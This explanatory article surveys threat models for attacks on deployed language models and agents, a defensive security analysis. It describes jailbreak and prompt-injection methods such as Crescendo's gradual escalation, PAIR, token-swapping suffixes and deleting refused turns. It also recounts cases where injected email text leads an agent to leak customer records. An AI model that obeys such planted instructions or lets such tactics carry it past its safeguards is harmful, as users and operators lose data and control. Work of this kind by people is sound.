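# Realistic threat models for attacks on deployed AI systems

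## Attackers, access and the main types of attack

A threat model states an attacker's goal, access, knowledge, resources and permitted number of attempts against a given system. Security engineers write threat models for all kinds of software, mainly to decide which defences are worth paying for. Large language models, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one), have made this harder. Companies now build them into customer-service chatbots, email assistants, coding tools and agents, which are systems where the model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. Ordinary written language can be enough to attack any of these systems, so almost anyone can try. Attackers therefore differ mostly in what they can reach, how often they can try and what they stand to gain.

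### The parts of a threat model

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts the goals of attackers on machine learning systems into four groups: disrupting a service, making it produce output that serves the attacker, obtaining restricted information, and enabling misuse by bypassing the owner's limits on output. Access also takes four forms. Attackers with query access can send the system messages, and those with resource control can change a document or web page that the system will read later. Control of the training data or of the model itself is rarer, and attacks on deployed systems mostly need only messages or planted documents. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the system, including the model's internal parameters, to "black-box", where they know almost nothing beyond what the system returns.

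Four more parts of a threat model tend to get less space, though they often decide the outcome. The first is the attempt budget, which is the number of prompts, retries or fresh conversations the attacker can make. The second is feedback, meaning what the attacker sees after each attempt. An attacker typing into a chatbot reads every reply, but one who plants text on a web page may never learn what happened to it. The third and fourth are the money and time an attack takes and the risk of being caught. A provider can influence all four. The defences NIST lists include caps on the number of queries, less detailed output, activity logs and bans.

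*Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract the hidden instructions that companies give their models, has a threat model for an ordinary chat service that makes a good template. The attacker knows only that a language model is behind the chat interface. They send and read text within "practical rate limits and cost constraints". For example, the attacker could be using an imaginary shop's website, where the chatbot answers questions about deliveries and has no tools or access to customer records.

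| Part | The shop's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain the hidden instructions the shop wrote for the model |
| Access | The public chat window |
| Knowledge | That a language model is answering, but not which one or with what defences |
| Attempts | As many messages as the rate limit allows |
| Feedback | Every reply in full, but no view of the model's internals |
| Cost | Time, plus any usage fee |
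| Risk of being caught | Small if the shop requires no login and nobody reads the logs |

The feedback listed in the table doesn't let this attacker tell a true extraction from an invented one, because they have no copy of the real instructions to compare it with. *Just Ask* handles this by checking whether repeated attempts and different methods yield the same text. The last row has no counterpart in that paper's threat model and depends entirely on the shop. Small changes to the product also change the table. For example, if the shop connects the chatbot to its order database, the attacker has something worth stealing.

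### What a deployed system adds to a model

A bare model takes in text and returns text. A deployed system combines the model with the instructions, filters, data sources, tools, accounts and monitoring that surround it in real use. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the model's input as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is everything else the system fetches, such as retrieved documents, web pages, tool outputs and stored memories. The model should follow s and u, and treat d only as material to work on.

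Nothing in the model enforces that division. All three parts arrive as one stream of tokens. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Vendors publish rankings that place the provider's rules above the developer's and the developer's above the user's, and that give a fetched web page no authority. They train models to respect the ranking, but Damianakis and Psounis cite measurements in which widely used models failed to do so reliably.

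Deploying a model within a larger system can make attacks harder to carry out, but it can also make them more harmful. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a critique of research on attacks that fool classifiers, stress that the model is usually a small component of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for instance, looks at content only after a long pipeline of other defences against automation and improper access, so an attack that beats the model in isolation may never reach it. However, access to tools and data increases the harm an attack can do. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a method for assessing risks in agents, note that harm arises only once a model's failure spreads through the application to whatever it is connected to. For example, the shop's original chatbot can embarrass the shop, but if the same model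 is connected to the order database, the same weakness can cause it to leak the database.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, which leads to mistakes in threat modelling because the user is typically the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection.

A jailbreak is input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or told it to refuse. The attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts it, and controls the input directly. Many jailbreaks have no obvious victim. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) contrasts them in this respect with the attacks it covers, in which an outsider causes a coding model to write insecure code and so harms the programmer and everyone who later runs the program. If a user gets a chatbot to explain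 how to commit a crime, any harm falls on someone else, and only if the user later acts on the answer.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. It is direct if the attacker types the text as a user, and indirect if they place it in something the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate never uses the recruiter's system, but the recruiter, who is the user, gets a corrupted result. NIST likewise notes that third parties carry out indirect attacks and that in many cases the primary user is harmed. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting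 on the outsider's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks no fix removes the flaw.

Jailbreaks and injections can overlap. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding trusted instructions. Forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection that breaks no safety rule. A jailbreak sent to a model with no system prompt has no operator instructions to override. If a planted document contains jailbreak wording, both labels apply.

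They also state the injector's aim as a formula:

sup over x ∈ Vᵏ of Pr[ Judge(R, O) = True ]

The attacker looks for a text x, made of k tokens from the vocabulary V, that gives the highest probability that the model's response R meets the objective O according to a judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded). "Sup", for supremum, refers to the best result any such text could achieve. With 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 there are about 10²⁵⁰ candidates, and the formula doesn't limit how many the attacker can try. Real attackers try a tiny fraction of them. In two public competitions whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. The formula covers only the best text that exists, but a defender also has reason to care about the texts people actually find.

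### Single-turn, multi-turn and escalating attacks

A single-turn attack consists of one prompt and is judged by the one reply it gets. Under the definition in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), the attacker submits each request to the target once, with no follow-up, but may consult other models as often as they like while writing it. A single-turn attack can therefore take a lot of effort to prepare. The paper reports an attack success rate (ASR), which here means the share of test requests that get a reply its judge classifies as unsafe.

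A multi-turn attack spreads over several exchanges in one conversation, and the earlier exchanges shape the later replies. Repeated attempts alone don't make an attack multi-turn. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks in dialogue, describes two well-known methods. In PAIR, an attacking model uses each response from the target to refine its prompt, and it succeeds in about twenty queries. In Crescendo, the attacker uses innocuous requests to build up shared context in the conversation. No single turn looks unsafe, so a filter that scores one message at a time has little to detect.

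Crescendo is also the standard example of an escalating attack, which starts with something harmless or minor and moves in steps to the harmful request or action. "Escalation" has three different meanings in this literature, and an attack can involve any of them without the others.

In some multi-turn attacks, the request grows bolder as the conversation continues. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced one such attack, Crescendo, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). They compare it to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a larger one. *PsychoPass* (2026), which analyses the course of such conversations, used a version in which every turn builds on the target's last response and goes one step further. A judging model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and the attack fails if no score reaches 0.8 within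 eight turns.

An adaptive attacker changes approach after a refusal. The requests need not become bolder. PAIR, for example, pursues the same goal throughout and changes only the wording. Many tools both adapt to refusals and escalate their requests. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) ran Crescendo from a script of gradually stronger turns but allowed up to two substitutions per prompt, depending on whether the model had complied or refused.

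Escalation can also mean that access widens, from text to tools to data. This is closest to what security engineers call privilege escalation, in which an intruder with a minor foothold gains further rights. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats prompt injection as the initial break-in and jailbreaking as the privilege escalation that follows, with "privilege" meaning use of abilities the model would otherwise withhold. In an agent, the tools' permissions matter at least as much. Van hamme and colleagues model a small business whose agent handles support email. A malicious customer sends a message with instructions hidden in an attachment, and the agent looks up other customers' records and sends them to the attacker. The attacker's access widens from email to the customer database after one message and within a single agent turn, so this kind of escalation doesn't require a conversation.

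### Four tests of realism

Four questions help to identify which working attacks a deployment is likely to face. Does the attacker have the access that the attack assumes? Is the goal worth the time and money? Is there an easier way to achieve it? Has anyone been seen using the attack?

Eykholt and colleagues apply much the same reasoning to a published attack on a hospital model that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker, a nurse or doctor, makes a series of decoy requests so that the one they care about goes unnoticed. The attack requires full knowledge of the detection model, which medical staff are unlikely to have. Even its weaker version requires knowledge of 30% of a week's access log, or nearly 25,000 requests, while a physician seeing 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in that time. Technical staff might have the necessary access, but they could bypass the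 detector altogether and so would have little reason to use the attack.

The malicious customer is a much more realistic attacker, because a support address is open to the public by design, the attack takes little technical skill, and customer records have obvious value. Van hamme and colleagues apply the same filter in their method. They keep only attackers with a credible motive and a viable access path, then assume that those attackers will take the easiest route.

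Attackers who have to probe a system repeatedly risk being detected. In experiments by Eykholt and colleagues on image classifiers, an attacker without inside knowledge needed 63 queries on average to fool an ordinary model and 72 to fool a hardened one. The queries were so similar that a simple detector caught the attacker before the attack succeeded in 87 of 100 trials against the hardened model. Mixing in innocent queries helped the attacker, but it took extra queries and required guessing how far back the detector's records went. David C expects something similar with language models, where attackers will probably have to refine an injection through trial and error, and the failed tool calls can expose them. Eykholt and colleagues concede that such detection doesn't help against an attacker whose finished attack works the first time.

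Attacks seen in practice are often cruder than those in the research. The same critique cites a study of a working phishing detector. The study found a few evasive web pages, none of which used a published attack algorithm. The phishers had blurred and cropped images and misspelled words.

### Possible, demonstrated, attempted, harm caused

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a rating for the evidence behind each entry. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised attempt to break a system) or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that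 lets defenders sort the catalogue by this rating. MITRE applies a stricter standard to ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional attacks, and excludes any behaviour that is hypothetical or "only seen in a lab".

Real attackers often fail, so the top rating is worth splitting in two, which makes four ratings in all. An attack is possible if researchers have made it work under conditions they chose. It is demonstrated if testers have made it work on a realistic or shipped system. It is attempted if real attackers have tried it, successfully or not, and it has caused harm if somebody lost data, money or something else of value as a result. Attacks don't always earn these ratings in order, because criminals can try things that no researcher has written up.

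There is evidence for prompt injection at several of these levels. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. Microsoft confirmed the flaw, so the attack has been demonstrated on a product in use. They also cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found injected instructions at more than 12,000. Any instructions that were meant to cause harm are evidence of attempted attacks, but the scan does not establish that any system obeyed them.

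There is less evidence about harm, and it is harder to interpret. In August 2026 the security foundation OWASP published a new edition of its ten leading risks for language-model applications, and practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not have made the list if the ranking had used recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if attackers had found easier ways to get what they wanted.

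## Do researchers assume the attackers that deployments face?

The complaint that security researchers study the wrong attackers predates ChatGPT and comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Most of that research concerned classifiers, which sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam", and many of its best-known attacks used gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would shift the model's output, so an attacker can use it to choose which changes to make. Computing it exactly requires the model's internal parameters, which companies rarely share.

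### Simple attacks and complicated research

For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) worked with Microsoft to attack deployed systems with millions of users, and had the unusual advantage of seeing every component. They concluded that simple attacks were more likely than mathematically optimised ones and just as hard to stop. Weaknesses were often in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the later models still processed it.

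They also found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the model's architecture and parameters. A system could therefore stop answering anyone who sends several suspicious inputs. This follows an old security principle called "work factor", under which a defence works if breaking it takes more effort than the gain is worth to the attacker.

Meanwhile the research kept growing. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, counted more than 2,300 papers in six years and cited a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they weren't equipped to protect their models.

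The complaint that researchers assume unrealistic attackers got its slogan from the title of a paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The paper argues that real attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority. Part of the evidence comes from a security company's phishing detector, which was unsure about some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been around for decades.

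In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the resources an attack takes by counting queries, which would miss the time the winners spent thinking. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the top security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort.

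Near the end of their conference talk, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The phishing sample can't settle the question because it contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) nevertheless repeats the complaint about unrealistic attackers for network intrusion detection systems, which outsiders normally can't query at all.

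### What practitioners say outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the gap between the attackers that researchers assume and those that deployments face. Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 people who worked with AI through social media, personal contacts and online communities. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions about the respondents and their employers, one of their AI projects, and their experience of AI security. The project questions covered who could access the data, the model and its outputs, how many queries an outsider could make, and how much of the data came from public sources.

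| Part of the system | Not accessible | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Sending inputs to the model | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| The model's outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

In the most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of respondents, outsiders could send queries and see the outputs but had no other access. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. A gradient-based white-box attack on a running model needs access to both the model and its inputs, which only 4.1% of respondents allowed. Black-box attacks were feasible against 34.6%.

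Eight of the eleven published black-box attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 36% allowed no queries, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and another 16% set no limit. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited, so the 4.8% figure understates how many deployments these attacks could work against. In total, 28.8% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

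Attacks on training data showed a similar gap. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning (corrupting a model by tampering with its training data), the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the data. Few respondents took that share of their data from public sources, where a stranger could tamper with it. However, 48.1% of respondents adapted models made by third parties, which an attacker could tamper with before the company downloads them.

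In a survey, Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they considered were possible against some respondents' systems, but that research is "often too generous with the attacker". The answers are self-reported and come mostly from Europe and North America. The team also didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence about companies that build products on somebody else's language model.

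### The case for ordinary security measures

If strong attacks are rare, expensive defences against them may be a waste of money. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this as a calculation. A "robust" model is one that attackers can't reliably fool. Training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the result is usually less accurate on normal inputs. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, the robust one loses z of that accuracy, and a fraction p of all inputs are attacks. A normal error costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. Leaving out training costs, the two models are equally good when

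p · cₐ · (A − z) = (1 − p) · cₙ · z

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents by resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm it adds through extra mistakes on everyone else's inputs. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = A · p. With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs hostile, the robust model is worth using only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

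The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack and a normal error cost the same, which Raff and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. A fraudster who tricks a loan model may move the money abroad, while an honest customer who got a loan by mistake may pay it back. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as a normal error, the same formula shows that the robust model is worthwhile until it loses about 48 points of accuracy.

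They argue more from how likely attacks are and from cheaper ways to make them less likely. They consider white-box attacks impractical for the average company, because anyone with that much access has easier options. For example, an intruder who could manipulate a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily edit the patient's record. Black-box attacks that cause a wrong output are realistic, but a company can require a credit card or a key before it answers queries, add hand-written rules, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and audit a random sample of outputs.

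Robust models are most useful in two cases, both of which matter for language models: after a breach has exposed the model or its data, and in products that attackers can take apart at home. For example, researchers reverse-engineered the antivirus product Cylance, found text that its detector treated as a sign of safety, and pasted it into malicious files. Raff and colleagues see robust methods as one of the few viable remedies in such cases.

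### What language models and agents changed

Much of this older criticism assumed that attackers had little access and needed specialist mathematics to do better than guessing. Neither assumption holds for a public chatbot. Anyone can send it text and read the replies, so the access that a third of Grosse's respondents gave is now part of the product. Attacks can also be written in ordinary prose, and for these the gap between what researchers publish and what an unskilled attacker can type has narrowed.

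White-box access has become more common too. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone who downloads them can compute as many gradients as they like. These models fall under the exception for products that attackers can take apart at home. Published parameters can also help attackers target models whose parameters are secret, because attacks prepared on one model sometimes transfer to another.

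Agents change the calculation again because an outsider who can email a company may be able to reach its agent without an account, so the company has no account to lock after several suspicious attempts. The damage from a successful attack, cₐ in the formula, also grows with every tool the agent can use. The critics' advice to look at the whole system still applies. Evtimov and colleagues described a failure in which one component passes a bad input to the next, and much the same failure lets a malicious email cause an agent to empty a customer database.

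### Limiting jailbreaks by naturalness and computing

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tried to update the assumptions for chatbots in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. Some automated jailbreaks add gibberish to a request while others read like normal English, and some take far more computing than others, so comparing their success rates directly is misleading. Their threat model limits how unnatural the text may be and how much computing the attacker may use.

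Naturalness is measured by perplexity, which is high when a text contains unlikely sequences. The team counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of a trillion tokens, and used the counts to score every run of eight tokens in a prompt:

PPL(w₁, …, w₈) = [ 1 / ( P(w₂|w₁) · P(w₃|w₂) · … · P(w₈|w₇) ) ]^(1/7)

Here P(w₂|w₁) is the fraction of times w₁ was immediately followed by w₂. A prompt breaks the rule if a run scores above 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of natural text. Each jailbreak may use at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

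The attacker makes a single request through a chat window and can't remove the system prompt, but has the advantage of being able to study the target's parameters while preparing the request. The team tested five automated attacks on 300 harmful requests and used another model to judge the results. One attack, PRS, randomly swaps tokens in a suffix and keeps the changes that help. Against Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, it succeeded on 63% of requests with no limit on naturalness and on none with the naturalness filter. When the team changed PRS to try only swaps that passed the filter, it succeeded on 37%. PAIR, which writes in fluent English, passed the filter easily but never succeeded on more than 4% of requests against this model.

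Boreiko and colleagues reported in the workshop abstract for *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that even the best attacks, thoroughly adapted, struggled to exceed a 40% success rate against safety-tuned models. They took this as a sign that chatbots were less prone to attack than people had believed. In the full paper, however, the adapted PRS attack exceeded 40% on four of the ten safety-tuned models, reaching 84% on Starling 7B, and ranged from 2% to 37% on the other six. They say that their first adaptations of PRS were weaker, and that they settled on the final one after talking to its inventors. The success rates therefore reflect how good their attacks were at that point, and someone with more time or better ideas could raise them.

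The threat model leaves out much of what a chatbot's owner has to worry about. All five attacks are automated, but a jailbreak typed by hand would easily satisfy the limits on unnatural text and computing. The results don't show how often such a prompt would work. Multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo are missing too, and their innocuous messages would probably pass the filter. The threat model also omits planted documents or tools, and it doesn't count the attacker's time or the risk of getting caught. Testing with people alone wouldn't be enough, since Boreiko and colleagues point out that human testers have missed many unnatural but very successful automated attacks.

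### Nine pitfalls in research on language models

Realism also depends on the target, since a study can give the attacker plausible access and still test a model that nobody has deployed. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed all 72 papers built around language models that appeared at eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. The counts below include partial and likely cases.

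| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Nobody checks training data taken from the internet | 20 |
| Label inaccuracy | A model labels data and nobody checks its labels | 15 |
| Data leakage | The model may have seen the test material in training | 47 |
| Model collapse | A model learns from text that other models wrote | 10 |
| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 |
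| Context truncation | The input is too long, so the model misses part of it | 24 |
| Prompt sensitivity | The researchers use one fixed or vague prompt throughout | 23 |
| Surrogate fallacy | The researchers extend findings to models they didn't test | 34 |
| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model version | 62 |

Every paper had at least one of the nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances. About half of the papers use language models for security work, such as finding bugs, so the counts don't describe research on attacks alone. None of the pitfalls concerns the attacker's access or motives, so the study can't show whether the older complaint still holds.

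The last two pitfalls matter most to anyone who wants to apply a published result to their own system. To test how much the version matters, the team gave models a secret key and told them to protect it, then made 1,000 attempts to extract it using 16 kinds of attack. One version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. If a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", readers can't tell which version its results describe. Compression, which people use to run models on cheaper hardware, had a larger effect in some cases. One copy of the coding model CodeLlama 7B leaked the key in 18% of attempts at full precision and in 70% when compressed to two bits per parameter. A company that runs a compressed model can't safely assume that tests of the original apply to it.

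### The reply: attackers adapt

Researchers have a good reason to grant attackers generous access, because a defence that stops today's attacks may fail as soon as somebody studies it. The standard example from the era of classifiers is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Several defences had appeared to work because they stopped gradient-based attacks from finding a useful direction, although the inputs that would fool the model still existed. The paper presented ways around this and argued that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. More recently, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

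The critics partly agree. Evtimov and colleagues object that fixed benchmarks assume an attacker whose abilities never change, and note that people who know how high-scoring defences work keep breaking them. Grosse and colleagues advise against relying on a query limit in a security assessment, because a company can change the limit at any time.

Automation strengthens the reply, because it makes sophisticated attacks easy to run. In one example from Boreiko and colleagues, making PRS look natural raised the computing needed 60-fold, to about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in a minute. Someone still has to invent the attack, but once the code is public, other people can run it without understanding the mathematics. The observation that real attackers use simple tactics reflected what was easy at the time, which has since changed.

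Eykholt and colleagues object to the incentives that worst-case testing has created, though they accept that a perfectly secure model would be ideal. Reviewers expect a new defence to protect an isolated model against unlimited queries and attacks nobody has invented yet, but a new attack can get published with only a vague account of how anyone would carry it out. The result is a narrow range of defences. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely available IBM toolkit either filter hostile inputs or try to make the model handle them better. Lockouts and access controls hardly count as research by these standards, even though they may stop most real attackers.

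Worst-case tests are right for anyone who claims that a defence works in general. A company that sells a filter to thousands of customers doesn't know who will attack them, and one person who finds a way past the filter can share it with others. Worst-case tests are also right for a developer that publishes a model's parameters, because it can't limit queries or withdraw the model later, and for any system where a single successful attack would be disastrous, even if skilled attackers are rare.

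The critics are right about most spending decisions. The imaginary shop from the previous section gains little from knowing that a specialist with the model's parameters could extract its chatbot's instructions, especially if those instructions contain nothing secret. It should worry first about bored or dishonest customers with ordinary accounts and an evening to spare. Once the shop connects the chatbot to its order database, it should consider realistic attackers when deciding where to put limits and monitoring, and the worst case when deciding what the chatbot must never be able to do. For example, the chatbot must not be able to look up one customer's orders for another, even if an attacker controls every word the chatbot writes.

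## How single-prompt, multi-turn and escalating attacks work

Single-turn and multi-turn attacks both exploit gaps in models' refusal training, but they leave different evidence, so a check that catches one can miss the other.

### Why a single prompt can work

Training teaches a chatbot's model to predict text in an enormous collection of documents, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two flaws in this training, which it calls competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

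A model's objectives compete when following a harmless-looking instruction would make it harder to refuse. For example, an attacker can add rules about the answer's form that a typically worded refusal would break. Role-play works similarly, because a model following detailed instructions to play a character moves away from the voice in which it normally refuses. Wei and colleagues tested this explanation by reversing the rules about form while keeping the rest of the prompt. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answers to their test requests, which suggests that the content of the rules mattered, not just their presence.

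Mismatched generalisation explains why disguising a request works. A model's training documents cover far more than its safety training does, so the model may understand a request in a code or an unusual format that none of its refusal examples used. A larger model isn't necessarily safer, since it can understand more kinds of disguise. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

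A single-turn attack arrives in one message, so a filter that checks the input receives all of it. When the filter fails, it is usually because it can't interpret the message. For example, a small filtering model can't always read a code that the larger model under attack can. Checking the reply gives the defender a second chance, unless the attacker has asked for the answer in code too.

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, found signs of the same flaws in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public parameters. OpenAI had trained it to rank the operator's instructions above the user's and to reason about safety before answering. A familiar technique used alone produced harmful content in one of seven categories, and a combination of techniques did so in five. Shida and colleagues think the combination overloads the model's reasoning,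 but they didn't measure that. It's also possible that the model's training never included such combinations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two flaws as a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons safeguards fail are still not well enough understood.

### How earlier turns change the answer

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write each reply in a conversation as

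rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

Here t is the turn number, qₜ is the attacker's message in that turn, M is the target model and rₜ is its reply. The bar means "given", and Hₜ₋₁ is the history, which contains every earlier message and reply. On the first turn the history is empty, so the formula describes a single-turn attack. On the fourth turn, the model answers q₄ given three earlier messages and its three replies. The model can therefore refuse a request in one conversation and answer an identical request in another.

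Russinovich, Salem and Eldan measured this effect in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* by making a mild request to Llama-2 70B for a short history of a particular swear word. They estimated the probability of compliance from how likely the reply was to begin with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". It was 36.2% when the request came first and 99.99% when it followed a harmless question about the history of English profanity. A further request, for a paragraph using the word, had an estimated 99.9% chance of success if the attacker called the word "it" and less than 1% if they spelled out what they meant. The model's own earlier reply had already supplied the part that would have looked objectionable in the request. This was one example about swearing on an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about more dangerous requests.

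In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used single-turn exchanges to train a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless replies by Llama 3 8B's internal activity. They then took the final reply from each of five successful Crescendo attacks and varied how much of the conversation came before it. The classifier tended to rate the same reply as less harmful when more of the conversation was included, and adding just one earlier turn usually caused the largest drop. The pattern also held for a version of the model with extra training against single-turn jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may be detecting some difference other than harmfulness.

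Bullwinkel and colleagues got nearly identical results when they pasted the whole history into a single message, which suggests that dividing it into turns has little effect. But *Speak Out of Turn* (2024) split harmful goals into smaller questions and found that the answers were less harmful when the questions arrived together than when they arrived over several turns. The results probably differ because Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted in the model's replies, while *Speak Out of Turn* combined only the questions.

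An attacker using an ordinary chat window has to get the model to produce its side of the conversation, but some programming interfaces give users more control. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that users of such interfaces may be able to edit the model's earlier replies, which they barred their own testers from doing. Where editing is possible, the attacker can write the entire history instead of building it up turn by turn.

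An operator can also limit how much conversation history the system keeps. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that systems with little or no history resist Crescendo better. The imaginary shop's delivery chatbot could probably manage with the last few exchanges, though customers would sometimes have to repeat themselves. A short history isn't a complete defence if a single earlier turn can make such a difference. Short tests can also mislead, since *SafeDialBench* (2025) found that models' safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply.

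### The attacker's loop

A multi-turn attacker sends a message, reads the reply and judges how close it comes to the goal. They then continue, rephrase the message, return to an earlier point in the conversation, start a new one or give up. This requires only the ability to send and receive text. A person can do it by hand, while automated tools typically use one model to write the messages and another to judge the replies.

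What happens after a refusal matters most to a defender. In the swearing experiment, the chance of compliance generally rose with each sentence of the model's earlier reply, except where a sentence acknowledged that the word was controversial. Attackers therefore have a reason to remove such sentences from the history. When a chatbot refused, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan edited their message and sent it again, or opened a new chat if the product didn't allow editing. Their automated tool edits and resends refused messages up to ten times per attack, deleting each one from the target's history but keeping a copy in its own record. The version in *PsychoPass* could retry only twice.

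After such a deletion, the attacker remembers the refusal but the model has no record of it. The provider can still keep a record by logging edited messages and abandoned chats. That log would show a cluster of refusals around one subject, whereas a log of the finished conversation might show only a polite discussion.

### The main families of multi-turn attack

Multi-turn attacks mostly draw on a few methods, and a single conversation can mix several of them.

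| Family | How it works | Access needed | Where a defender could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual steering, as in Crescendo (2024) | The attacker starts with a related harmless topic and builds each request on the last reply | A chat that keeps its history | The direction of the conversation, and the later replies |
| Step-by-step compliance | The attacker gets a minor request accepted, then asks for slightly more each time | A chat that keeps its history | Requests that grow more serious from turn to turn |
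| Persona adoption | The attacker sets up a role in which the request seems normal | Any chat; one message may be enough | The message that sets up the role, and replies given in character |
| Reframing after refusal | The attacker gives a refused request a new purpose or wording | A chat that allows further attempts | Refusals followed by close variants, including in deleted turns |
| Splitting a task | The attacker asks for innocent parts separately and puts the answers together | Several turns, sessions or accounts | Links between requests, if the defender can connect them |

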